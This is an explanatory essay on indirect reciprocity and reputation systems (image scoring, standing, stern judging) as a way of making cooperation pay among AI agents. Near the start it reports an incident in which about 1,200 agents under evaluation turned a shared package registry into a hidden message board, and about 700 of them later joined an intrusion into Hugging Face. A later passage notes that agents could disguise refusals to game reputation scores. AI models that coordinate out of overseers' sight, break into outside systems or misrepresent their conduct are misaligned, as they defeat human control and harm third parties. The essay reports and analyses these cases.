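# Indirect reciprocity and reputation systems as selection for cooperative AI agents

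## Why strangers cooperate, and why the question arises for AI agents

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that rests on reputation. One party gives something up to help another, the recipient never returns the help, and the helper benefits later from third parties who have heard about it. Biologists have worked on the idea since the 1970s because it offers an explanation for why people often help strangers they will never meet again, with no obvious gain to themselves. Economists came to the subject through commerce. As Nowak and Sigmund noted in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), more and more trade takes place between anonymous partners who deal with each other once, and these partners lack the long acquaintance that relatives or neighbours have.

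AI agents are starting to meet each other on similar terms. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues tasks and deals with others under little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can be held accountable for it. An agent that books freight for one company might ask a second company's agent for a price, rely on a delivery estimate from a third company's agent, and never deal with either again.

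Large groups of agents can already work together without anyone planning it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put roughly 1,200 agents into separate computing environments for a capability evaluation. The agents found a package registry that all of them could reach and turned it into a message board. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *Alignment by Socialization* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators also found agents that helped others with no benefit to themselves. "Cooperation" here therefore means accepting a loss so that someone else gains more, whether or not what they do together is good.

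### The donation game

Most of the theory starts from a simple model called the donation game. One player, the donor, can choose to give another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. For example, if c = 1 and b = 3, an agent could spend one minute of computing time checking a data file and save another agent three minutes.

If the donor helps, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If it refuses, nothing happens to either. In a single encounter the donor therefore does better by refusing, and this holds whatever the recipient is like. The trouble shows up once everybody reasons this way. Suppose two players each decide, at the same moment, whether to help the other. The payoffs to one of them are:

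| | The other player helps | The other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **This player helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **This player refuses** | 3 | 0 |

Each player earns one point more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 0. If both had cooperated, each would have got 2. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a conflict between individual and joint advantage.

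The same thing happens in a crowd. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives formulas for a population that mixes cooperators, who always help, with defectors, who never do. In a group of 51 cooperators and 50 defectors where everyone meets everyone else equally often, a cooperator has 50 cooperators among its 100 possible partners, so on average it receives 1.5, gives up 1 and keeps 0.5. A defector has 51 and gives up nothing, so it keeps 1.53. The gap of 1.03 stays the same however the mix changes. Yet the average per member is 2 in a population of only cooperators and 0 in one of only defectors.

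### Selection and stability

How such a population changes over time depends on selection. Selection requires only that players behave differently, that later players inherit or copy the behaviour of earlier ones, and that the behaviour that earns more is copied more. Players don't need to be rational or understand the game. Genes are one way to copy a strategy, but Nowak and Sigmund also count imitation and learning, so a company that adopts a rival's pricing policy has copied a strategy too.

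Among the 101 players, defectors earn 1.53 and cooperators 0.5, so selection leaves more defectors in the next generation. Defectors earn more in every generation until no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls from about 1 to 0. Selection therefore makes the population steadily poorer, although people tend to associate it with improvement. Nowak explains that this happens because a player's success depends on how common each behaviour is among the others.

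A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer with a different strategy earns less than the residents do. Universal defection passes this test: a lone cooperator pays 1 each time and gets nothing back. Universal, unconditional helping fails it, since a lone defector collects 3 while the residents make just under 2. The term carries no approval, then. It says only that a state of affairs, good or bad, will withstand a few deviants. (A whole cluster of newcomers arriving together is another matter, and can sometimes gain a foothold where a single one would die out.)

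Cooperation lasts only if something changes the payoffs so that helpers end up ahead. Nowak lists five mechanisms that can do this, including helping relatives and competition between groups. The two that matter for strangers are both forms of reciprocity.

### Repayment by the recipient, repayment by others

The biologist Robert Trivers started the theory of reciprocity with *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), which models how selection can work against cheaters who take help and return none. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses (in which one animal rids another of parasites), warning cries in birds, and human beings. In its basic form, this is direct reciprocity, in which A helps B and B later helps A.

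Direct reciprocity works when the same two players are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that after each encounter the pair meets again with probability w, and that each player helps until the other refuses, then refuses for good. Two such players can expect 1/(1 − w) encounters and earn 2 in each, for a total of 2/(1 − w). A player who refuses from the start gets 3 once and then nothing. Helping yields more when 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, so w must be above one third. In general, w must be above c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit.

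Another biologist, Richard Alexander, named indirect reciprocity and gave it its first full treatment. In *Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) wrote that in indirect reciprocity the helper expects the return from someone other than the recipient. He credited Trivers with already having seen this, under the name "generalized reciprocity". Alexander sketched two ways the return might arrive. Help might pass from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Or C might see A help B, and later help A for that reason.

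The circle is fragile. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled it and concluded that the loops would have to be fairly small, closed and long-lasting. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) discuss this result in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* and attribute the difference from their own, more hopeful results to the absence of reputation in the earlier model. Most later theory has followed the observer's route. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency that a helper earns from one party and spends with another.

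This arrangement requires a lot of watching, with everyone in the group "continually being assessed and reassessed," in Alexander's phrase, by past and possible future partners. He saw moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity, and he also described how people could cheat them. In one of his schemes, a player only pretends to help. A careless observer rewards him, while a keener observer notices the deception and avoids him.

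### Why direct reciprocity is weak among many agents

Direct reciprocity may be enough for AI agents that deal with the same partners for months, but it mostly won't be in a large open population. If 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and each has 100 encounters left, the chance that a given pair will meet again is about 1 percent, far below the one third that the example requires. An agent that cheats a partner will almost certainly never meet that partner again.

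Even when two agents meet again, direct repayment works only if each can offer something the other needs. An agent that translates contracts may never need anything from the agent that asked for a translation.

Victims can punish cheats without any records by refusing to help anyone from then on. Game theorists have shown that this threat can in principle sustain cooperation, because refusals spread through the population and eventually reach the cheat. But Nowak and Sigmund point out that the cheat feels the effect only after many rounds, many innocent players suffer in the meantime, and a single mistake can trigger the spread of refusals. To refuse only the cheat, other players need information about it, and a victim who has met the cheat once can't give them that information without a way to share it.

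### What plays the part of copying

AI agents have no offspring, so it isn't obvious that selection applies to them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that it does, using evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which match those above: variation, retention from one version to the next, and different rates of spread. Copying can take several forms among AI agents.

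One way selection can act on AI agents is through an operator's choice of model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each ran an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three language models and an attitude, selfish or collective, and the model wrote a strategy to match. The assistants played games in which each one's restraint would benefit the whole group. Each user then compared earnings with a randomly chosen peer, and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude the further ahead the peer was. In the larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone did badly.

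That is roughly what the donation game predicts for a population without reputations. The assistants in these games were anonymous, and each could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the assistants had reputations. Willis and colleagues caution that reputation is harder to use in games with many players at once than in games between two.

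Customers also do some of the copying, since a service that sells well gets more use and competitors imitate it, as Hendrycks observes of products generally. This can happen very fast with software. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a successful algorithm, unlike a human worker, can be at work in many organisations at once, and AI systems change orders of magnitude faster than human capabilities do.

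In training, developers keep the behaviour that scored well and build the next model from it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this process from choosing among finished models and calls it Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. A related process can occur within a single agent that learns from its own rewards, as in the simulated donation games of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026).

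All of these depend on what people reward. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with a model of lineages, which are successive copies of one agent. When only finished tasks count, a lineage that pursues nothing else does best. If the same lineage is moved to a setting where proper conduct sometimes decides which agents are copied, it dies out the first time conduct is the deciding factor.

Researchers disagree about how closely any of this resembles natural selection. Harris (2026) stresses in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that people decide which systems receive computing resources, and so which lineages grow. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, likens the process to domestication. That comparison seems apt for now, but the problem remains because breeders get the traits they select for, and operators who select only for earnings may get agents that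 earn by refusing to help.

### The proposal

The proposal examined here is to make helping earn more than refusing. Suppose agents could look up how a stranger had treated others, and helped only strangers with a good record. In the donation game, a player with a good record would still give up 1 and receive 3, for a gain of 2, while a defector would give up nothing and receive nothing. The copying that used to spread defectors would then spread cooperators. Even operators who weren't generous would pick cooperative agents, because other agents would be willing to deal with them.

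This idea is attractive partly because it requires only keeping track of what an agent does, not reading its intentions or agreeing on its values. The records can be incomplete, since Nowak's rule requires only that the probability of knowing a stranger's reputation exceed c/b, again one third in the example. The simplest scheme, image scoring, raises a player's score for each act of help and lowers it for each refusal. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) applies the approach to agents built on language models, and describes its appeal as extending cooperation from repeated pairs to large, changing populations.

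Hendrycks argues against relying on reciprocity at all. AI agents might well come to cooperate with one another, but reciprocity protects only those who have something to give, and people may one day have little to offer far more capable machines. This is a serious long-run worry, but it has less force while people still choose which agents to run and pay for, because an agent's reputation with people then affects how widely it spreads. A nearer difficulty is that selection might favour agents that merely look cooperative, since an agent's record can differ from its actual conduct.

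The proposal could work only if it meets four requirements. Others must be able to observe what an agent did, or at least obtain reliable evidence of it. A record must stay attached to the agent or operator that earned it, even though software is easy to copy and alter. An agent or operator must not be able to escape a bad record easily by returning under a new name. And the system must withstand false reports from parties that lie about others and from fake reviewers that praise their own side.

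## Image scoring: counting who has helped

In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model of image scoring, every player can see every other player's score. A player's score starts at zero, rises by one point each time they help, and falls by one point each time they refuse. Receiving help does not change it.

Players differ only in their threshold k, the lowest score at which they will help a recipient. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers, who start at zero, and everyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. A player with k = 2 helps only recipients who have helped at least two more times than they have refused. If the whole population had thresholds of 1 or higher, nobody would help a newcomer and no score would rise above zero. Nowak and Sigmund therefore call thresholds of 0 or less cooperative, and treat a population that settles on 1 or more as a win for defection.

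### A population of 100

They simulated 100 players with thresholds from −5, which meant helping everyone, to +6, which meant helping no one because scores stopped at +5. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. In each generation the computer picked 125 random donor-recipient pairs, so the average player had 2.5 encounters. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherited the threshold but started with a score of zero. The same two players hardly ever met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

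The first generation had a random mix of thresholds. Ten generations later there was little pattern yet, since 0 and −1 had become more common but so had +2 and +5. By generation 20 the thresholds −4, −1 and 0 dominated, and by generation 166 every player had k = 0, the strictest of the cooperative thresholds.

Nowak and Sigmund found that about two encounters per lifetime can be enough for cooperation to win. This is surprisingly few, because a defector with two encounters suffers for refusing only if it is a donor first and a recipient second, which happens a quarter of the time. But the conditions were easy. Recipients gained ten times what donors gave up, everyone knew every score, and half of the twelve possible thresholds were cooperative.

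In some versions, players also looked at their own score. Some helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was below a target, since they had no need for more reputation than that. The most successful of these players stopped at a score of 1 when everyone could see every act, but aimed for 4 when only some of the others saw each act, because any single good deed might go unnoticed. Other players helped if the recipient's score was high or their own was low, so a player with a low score would help anyone to raise it.

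In these versions, players helped in between 55 and 80 percent of encounters. When players looked only at their own score and not the recipient's, the figure fell below 0.1 percent. A good score brings no benefit if nobody treats its owner better, so players who helped others to earn one lost out. A public register of scores for AI agents would have the same problem unless the agents that consulted it refused to deal with low scorers.

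### How much the players must know

Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model so that they could use algebra to find the general conditions under which cooperation is stable. In this version, a player's score is either good or bad and depends only on what they did the last time they were a donor. Everyone starts with a good score. Players are either defectors, who never help, or discriminators, who help players with good scores and refuse those with bad ones. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient.

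A discriminator knows its partner's score with probability q. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) distinguishes this from whether anyone saw the partner act. A discriminator who doesn't know the score assumes that it is good and helps. Nowak and Sigmund showed in a related model that once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, those who are more trusting of strangers earn more than those who are warier. They compare the first act of help to an entrance fee for a club.

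One defector joins a population of discriminators, again with b = 3 and c = 1. A discriminator loses 1 in half of its rounds and gains 3 in the other half, so it earns 1 per round on average. The defector never helps, so it earns 1.5 per round while its score is good. Its first refusal makes its score bad. If q = 0.5, half of the donors it meets after that don't know its score is bad and help anyway, so it still earns 0.75 per round. The defector therefore earns 0.5 per round more than a discriminator before its first refusal and 0.25 less afterwards.

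Whether defecting pays then depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose that each round leads to another with a fixed probability, and that players get five rounds on average. The defector keeps its good score for 1.67 of them and earns 2.5 in that time. It earns another 2.5 in the remaining 3.33 rounds, for a total of 5, and a discriminator also earns 5. So with q = 0.5, discriminators can hold out against defectors only if the average number of rounds is more than five. In general it must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which gives these values for b = 3 and c = 1:

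| Probability q of knowing the partner's score | Earnings per round of an exposed defector | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | more than 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | more than 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | more than 11 |
| 0.35 | 0.975 | more than 41 |
| 1/3 | 1 | no number is enough |

At q = 1/3 an exposed defector earns as much as a discriminator, so it never loses its early lead. This is why q must exceed c/b. The table also shows that barely meeting this condition isn't much use. When q falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the number of rounds needed more than doubles, and at 0.35 an agent would need more than 41 encounters under the same name before honesty earned more than defection. With the simulation's payoffs and full knowledge, about 1.2 rounds are enough.

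Pollock and Dugatkin had arrived at essentially the same discriminating strategy in a different way in 1992. They called it observer tit-for-tat, after the strategy of doing to a partner whatever that partner did last time. A discriminator instead copies what the partner did to somebody else.

### The need for a head start

Those two conditions concern a population in which nearly everyone already discriminates, and they don't explain how discrimination became common. A lone discriminator among defectors helps strangers it knows nothing about, but nobody helps it, so it earns less than the defectors and disappears.

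Discriminators win only if their share of the population starts above a threshold. A good score benefits its holder only when the donor is a discriminator and knows the score. In a very long game, q multiplied by the share of discriminators must therefore exceed c/b. With q = 0.5 in the running example, the threshold is two thirds of the population. Shorter games raise the threshold by a factor of (R + 1)/(R − 1), where R is the average number of rounds. For ten rounds, it is about 81 percent, or 41 percent if everyone knows every score.

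If AI agents adopted score-checking one by one, the early adopters would lose money and the practice would die out, at least in this model. The owner of a marketplace could avoid this by requiring every agent on it to check scores from the first day. Raising q would also help, because better information lowers both the threshold and the number of rounds.

### The likeness to Hamilton's rule

Nowak and Sigmund's condition has the same form as the one William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s for helping relatives, with acquaintance, q, in place of relatedness, r. Hamilton found that selection favours helping a relative when r exceeds c/b. Relatedness here is the probability that donor and recipient share a gene by descent, which Nowak gives as one half for brothers and one eighth for cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection would favour helping a brother but not a cousin.

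The reasoning behind the two rules is similar. The donor always bears the cost, but in a family the benefit returns to the donor's side only when the recipient carries the same gene for helping. With reputation, it returns only when some later donor knows what the first donor did. Relatedness between two family members is fixed, but people can raise q by keeping better records.

Unlike Hamilton's simple formula, indirect reciprocity also requires a minimum number of rounds and a threshold share, so a q above c/b is necessary but not sufficient. Hamilton's rule is also more contested than the comparison suggests. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general version covers every case of natural selection, even those without relatedness, and this abstractness leaves room for debate about what it explains.

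### What happens in larger groups

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that full knowledge of everyone's score is an idealisation. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, and only they and the recipient updated the donor's score. Each player kept its own score for every other player, starting at zero for those it knew nothing about. As before, a donor who helped lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. Players averaged 20 encounters per generation, whatever the size of the group.

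Over ten million generations, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50, and 18 percent in groups of 100. The ten onlookers who saw each act were half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. By the end of a generation, a player in a group of 20 had seen an average of five or six acts by each of the others, while a player in a group of 100 had seen about one. Larger groups can make up for this only if each member has more encounters.

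These numbers would rule out indirect reciprocity among thousands of agents if the number of eyewitnesses stayed at ten, but software need not depend on eyewitnesses. If every act went into a record that any agent could consult, q would not have to fall as the population grew. The practical question is whether anyone can produce such a record and keep it accurate.

### Why cooperation comes and goes

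Nowak and Sigmund also ran the full-knowledge simulation for much longer, with 300 pairings per generation. This time, one offspring in a thousand took a random threshold instead of its parent's. Cooperation was no longer permanent, and long periods of it alternated endlessly with shorter bursts of defection.

In a population of discriminators, everyone helps, so everyone has a good score. An unconditional helper in that population behaves the same way and earns the same amount, so selection favours neither type, and the share of unconditional helpers drifts up and down by chance. Once that share is high enough, defectors can exploit the unconditional helpers and spread. Strict discriminators later overcome the defectors, and the cycle begins again.

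Even a small share of unconditional helpers can undermine cooperation. In the ten-round example with q = 0.5, the threshold of 81 percent allows fewer than one unconditional helper in five. When Nowak and Sigmund left unconditional helpers out of the simulation, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

In the simulations these helpers spread by chance, but among AI agents they could be common by design, because developers may well train agents to help whoever asks. Each such agent would be good to deal with, but it would help agents with bad records as readily as agents with good ones, which would make a good record less valuable.

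Cooperation can be safer when defectors try to invade often. Nowak and Sigmund showed this in a version of their model with exactly two rounds, in which everyone acts as both donor and recipient in each round and knows all the scores after the first. For b = 3 and c = 1, defectors fail at once if more than two thirds of the population are discriminators, and take over if fewer than half are. Between these values, defectors spread for a while, but discriminators also gain at the expense of unconditional helpers. The defectors then die out, leaving more discriminators than before. Frequent invasions therefore raise the share of discriminators again before it drifts below half, as it could during a long period without invasions. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the middle range disappears in their version with a random number of rounds.

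Mistakes also alter the cycle. If players sometimes fail to give help they intended to give, some well-meaning players get bad scores, and discriminators and unconditional helpers no longer act alike. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund explain that selection then holds these two types at a specific ratio instead of letting the ratio drift. With enough discriminators, all three types can coexist, although chance fluctuations may eventually end this.

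*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes defection as being as likely as cooperation in the early models. That fits the groups of 50 above but is too pessimistic for the groups of 20. The paper also mentions a separate flaw in image scoring: a discriminator who refuses to help a defector lowers its own score.

### Do people behave like discriminators?

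Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the idea with Swiss students. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Science’: An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000) reports that there were 79 students in eight groups of about ten. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes the procedure. The students played under pseudonyms, and the experimenters told them that nobody could repay a gift directly. Each student was a donor six times and a receiver six times. The donor saw all of the receiver's earlier choices and then decided whether to give up 2 francs so that the receiver would get 4. At the end the students collected their money anonymously.

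In seven of the eight groups, the receivers who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Students who rarely gave were the choosiest and supported only players with very high scores.

The set-up was well within the range where the theory allows cooperation. With b = 4, c = 2 and full knowledge of past choices, the formula requires more than three rounds, and each student had twelve encounters. But the experiment tested only whether people discriminate by reputation. It did not test whether discriminators spread, because the students brought their habits from outside and did not copy the strategies of the top earners.

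People seem to do the same outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created new profiles on a website whose members offer each other services for free. The profiles differed only in their history of serving others. The researchers used them to send requests to members around the world, who were more likely to grant a request if the profile had a history of serving.

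Being watched also changes how people behave. Nowak and Sigmund's review of later experiments reports that many players became more than twice as likely to give when they knew others would hear about it. Some players gave even when nobody would find out, so concern for reputation can't be the only motive. An observer can't tell from a generous player's score whether the player gave for the sake of reputation or for some other reason.

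Selection depends on whether helpers end up better off, and the experiments disagree about this. In one series, players who gave more also received more but ended up with slightly less money overall. In another experiment, those who gave often tended to finish with the most. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that the results may differ because the second experiment had more rounds and its players saw a recipient's whole history instead of only the last move. The advantage of generosity appeared only after about a dozen rounds.

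## Standing: telling justified refusal from defection

Under image scoring, a refusal lowers the donor's score whoever the recipient was. A discriminator that refuses a defector is scored the same as a defector that refuses a helper. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discriminator saves 1 by refusing but may miss out on 3 the next time it needs help. An unconditional helper gives up the 1 and keeps its good score. Each discriminator would therefore do better if it helped everyone and left it to others to refuse defectors.

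If anything, better record-keeping makes this problem worse, because when everyone knows every score, every refusal of a defector counts against the player who made it. Sigmund, who built the image-scoring model with Nowak, calls the strategy paradoxical in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (2015) because discriminators uphold cooperation by punishing bad players but damage their own reputations when they do.

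### What mistakes do to image scoring

The flaw in image scoring has no effect in a population where everyone discriminates and nobody makes mistakes, because nobody there has a bad score. In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein cast doubt on strategies that look only at the recipient's score. Milinski recounts that their model had a more complex population structure than Nowak and Sigmund's, and that standing did better in it than scoring. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors, whereas standing can.

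Suppose that every donor knows every score and helps only recipients with good scores, but 5 percent of intended donations fail, perhaps because a server is down. If everyone starts with a good score, 95 percent have one after each player has been a donor once, about 90 percent after the second time, and fewer than half after the fourteenth. Eventually nobody has a good score and nobody helps. Bad scores accumulate because each one leads on average to one refusal, which creates a new bad score to replace it, and every failed donation adds another.

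An unconditional helper in this population has a good score 95 percent of the time, because only its own failures count against it. It earns more than the discriminators, so unconditional helpers now spread by selection and not just by chance. This again lets defectors spread.

### Sugden's remedy

The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), twelve years before the image-scoring model. Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses it by failing to help a recipient in good standing, but not by failing to help a recipient who has lost it. Nowak and Sigmund wrote in 1998 that they thought this idea came close to how indirect reciprocity really works.

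Take three agents, A, B and C, who all discriminate and all have good reputations. C tries to help A, but the attempt fails. What happens next depends on the rule for judging:

| Encounter | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| C fails to help A | C becomes bad | C becomes bad |
| B meets C | B refuses and becomes bad | B refuses and stays good |
| A meets B | A refuses and becomes bad | A helps and stays good |
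| C meets A | C refuses and stays bad | C helps and becomes good |

Under image scoring, one accident leaves all three agents with bad scores after three encounters, and none will help another again unless one does so by mistake. Under standing, only C ever has a bad reputation, and C regains a good one at its first chance to help.

However, Panchanathan and Boyd point out that a player who uses standing needs to know something about why others acted as they did, while a player who uses image scoring needs to know only what they did. In the example, A can't judge B's refusal without knowing that C was in bad standing at the time. A list of who helped and who refused would mislead A unless it also showed each recipient's standing at the time.

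### The leading eight

Standing is one of many possible social norms. In this theory, a social norm combines a rule for judging donors' actions with a rule for acting on those judgments. If reputations are either good or bad, an observer who considers the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's choice to help or refuse has eight possible cases to judge. Each case can be judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 judging rules. A donor who knows both reputations faces four possible cases and can help or refuse in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Pairing each judging rule with each action rule gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms.

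Ohtsuki and Iwasa went through all of them and found only eight that keep cooperation stable at a high level when everyone shares the same opinion of each player. They named these the leading eight. Image scoring is not among them. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, sum up what the eight have in common in four principles:

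- Good players help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good player can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad player can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Image scoring lacks the third principle. The fourth matters because players keep making mistakes, and without a way to recover from them, everyone would end up in bad standing.

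The eight norms differ only in three cases: a good player helps a bad one, a bad player helps a bad one, and a bad player refuses a bad one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives the eight combinations.

In two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging, an observer can ignore the donor's own reputation and look only at the donor's choice and the recipient's reputation. The donor becomes:

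| | After helping a good recipient | After refusing a good recipient | After helping a bad recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge those who help a bad recipient. This difference would matter a good deal for AI agents trained to help whoever asks. Such an agent would keep its good reputation under simple standing even when it helped defectors, but under stern judging it would lose that reputation each time it helped an agent with a bad one. Its operator would then have a reason to make it more selective. Some operators would probably object to a system that marked their agents down for helping.

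Under both norms, a bad player becomes good by refusing to help another bad player, which Sigmund finds rather odd. The player gives up nothing by refusing, and two bad players could clear their records by turning each other down. This does little harm where nearly everyone is good, since bad players then seldom meet, but the designer of a real system would want to prevent it.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested whether a player could gain by acting differently when everybody judges in the same way, so their test does not cover players who judge differently. According to Sigmund, neither simple standing nor stern judging has an advantage when a population contains only those two. If unconditional helpers or defectors join them, either defectors take over or the two norms coexist, with a slight advantage for stern judging.

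### When helping is the best reply

Ohtsuki and Iwasa could list every norm because each case had a definite verdict. Glynatsi and colleagues instead derived a general condition that also covers verdicts that depend on chance and errors that are not rare. They assume a very large population, a very long game, and one shared opinion of each player.

A donor's choice has two consequences for the donor. Helping costs c at once, and it changes the chance of coming away with a good reputation. Let g be that chance if the donor helps and r the chance if it refuses. Let V be the amount by which a player with a good reputation will out-earn an otherwise identical player with a bad one over the long run. Helping is then the best reply if

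(g − r) × V > c

and refusing is the best reply if the left side is smaller than c. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if the action it prescribes is the best reply for every combination of donor's and recipient's reputations.

V equals b when donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and nobody takes the donor's own reputation into account. Each choice a player makes as a donor resets its reputation, so the difference between a good player and a bad one lasts only until both have next been donors. Until then, the good player receives b whenever it is a recipient, and the bad player receives nothing. Since the two roles are equally likely, a player is a recipient once, on average, before its next turn as a donor.

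In the running example V is therefore 3, and c is 1. Under image scoring without errors, helping always makes the donor good and refusing always makes it bad, so g − r = 1 and the left side is 3 whoever the recipient is. Discrimination is stable only if the left side is above 1 when the recipient is good and below 1 when the recipient is bad. The flaw in image scoring is that it can't meet both conditions, because the left side doesn't depend on the recipient.

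Under simple standing, the left side is also 3 when the recipient is good, but it is 0 when the recipient is bad, because the donor is judged good whether it helps or refuses. Refusing bad recipients is then the best reply. Under stern judging, the left side is −3 for a bad recipient, so refusing is better by a wider margin. A donor who helps a bad recipient under simple standing loses only the 1 that helping takes from its payoff. Under stern judging, it also loses a good reputation worth 3, for a total of 4.

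The same reasoning suggests a way to repair image scoring without considering the recipient's reputation when judging a donor. If a refusal made the donor bad only one time in three, g − r would be 1/3 and the left side would be 1. Helping and refusing would then have the same payoff, so discriminators would neither lose nor gain by discriminating, and other strategies could drift into the population by chance. Sigmund mentions a more promising variant by Ulrich Berger, in which players look at two of the recipient's past actions and tolerate a single refusal. Berger found that this can keep cooperation stable, so image scoring can work without information about whom a donor refused, but only if it tolerates some refusals.

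Forgiveness can also be too easy. Glynatsi and colleagues describe sixteen further norms that support full cooperation when errors are rare. Under these norms, a bad player refuses to help a good recipient and still becomes good again. The bad player misses b but keeps the c that a good player would have given up by helping, so V is only b − c. Since V must exceed c, cooperation is stable only if b is more than twice c. For the leading eight, b only needs to exceed c when errors are rare.

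### How much error the norms can stand

Real records contain mistakes, and Glynatsi and colleagues work out the effect of three kinds. Observers see a refusal as help with probability e. An attempt to help fails with probability m. With probability a, a donor who should be judged good is judged bad, or the reverse.

A donor who tries to help a good recipient succeeds with probability 1 − m, and even a failed attempt passes for help with probability e. If the donor refuses, observers think that it helped with probability e. The difference between these chances is (1 − m)(1 − e). Errors of judgment shrink it further by a factor of 1 − 2a, since judgments that were wrong half the time would carry no information at all. Failed attempts reduce the benefits that players receive and the costs that they pay in the same proportion, so this effect cancels out. For both stern judging and simple standing,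 cooperation is then stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − e)(1 − m)(1 − 2a)]

With m and a both at 5 percent, this gives:

| Share e of refusals that pass for help | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.34 |
| 0.9 | 11.70 |

In the running example b/c is 3, so cooperation would remain stable until about 61 percent of refusals were mistaken for help. If the other two errors are absent, the condition becomes 1 − e > c/b, where 1 − e is the chance that observers recognise a refusal. This has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's rule that q > c/b, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score.

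Glynatsi and colleagues note that defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did. Doing so would raise e, so the margin is less comfortable than it looks. Their model gives every player the same e, but the calculation also works for a single agent with its own e. An agent that could disguise more than 61 percent of its refusals would earn more by refusing than by helping, even if observers nearly always detected everyone else's refusals.

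In earlier simulations, stern judging was often the most successful of the leading eight. It doesn't tolerate more errors than simple standing, since the two share the same threshold. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging did better because deviants lose more under it. They compared each of the two norms with all 15 other ways of acting on the same reputations, at error rates of 10 percent, and deviants fell further behind under stern judging. This is consistent with the losses of 1 and 4 in the example without errors.

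Another of the eight norms, called staying, remains stable over the widest range of errors. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed it in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* as a rule of abstaining from judgment when the recipient is bad. The donor's reputation then stays as it was, whatever the donor does. Good players can refuse bad ones without harming their own reputations, and two bad players can no longer clear their records by refusing each other. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer and does more harm to the player who has it. If a tenth of the population is bad and 5 percent of judgments are wrong, but observers always see correctly what donors did, V is about 3.30 instead of 3.

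Donors might also have a stronger option than refusal. Glynatsi and colleagues consider one in which a donor gives up some of its own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β. A bad player then misses b and loses β, which raises V to b + β under norms that otherwise resemble the leading eight. This makes cooperation easier to maintain, provided punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's own payoff too much.

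### Do people use standing?

The experiments that showed people rewarding helpers could not distinguish image scoring from standing, because both predict that helpers will get more help. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested a case where the predictions differ. In each of 23 groups of seven, which played for 16 rounds, one member had secret instructions never to help. A donor paired with this player had a good reason to refuse. Image scoring predicts that the others will penalise the donor for refusing, while standing predicts that they won't.

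The others penalised donors who had refused the constant refuser almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this and made up for the refusal by being more generous to everyone else. They would have had no reason to do so if they had trusted the others to see the refusal as justified.

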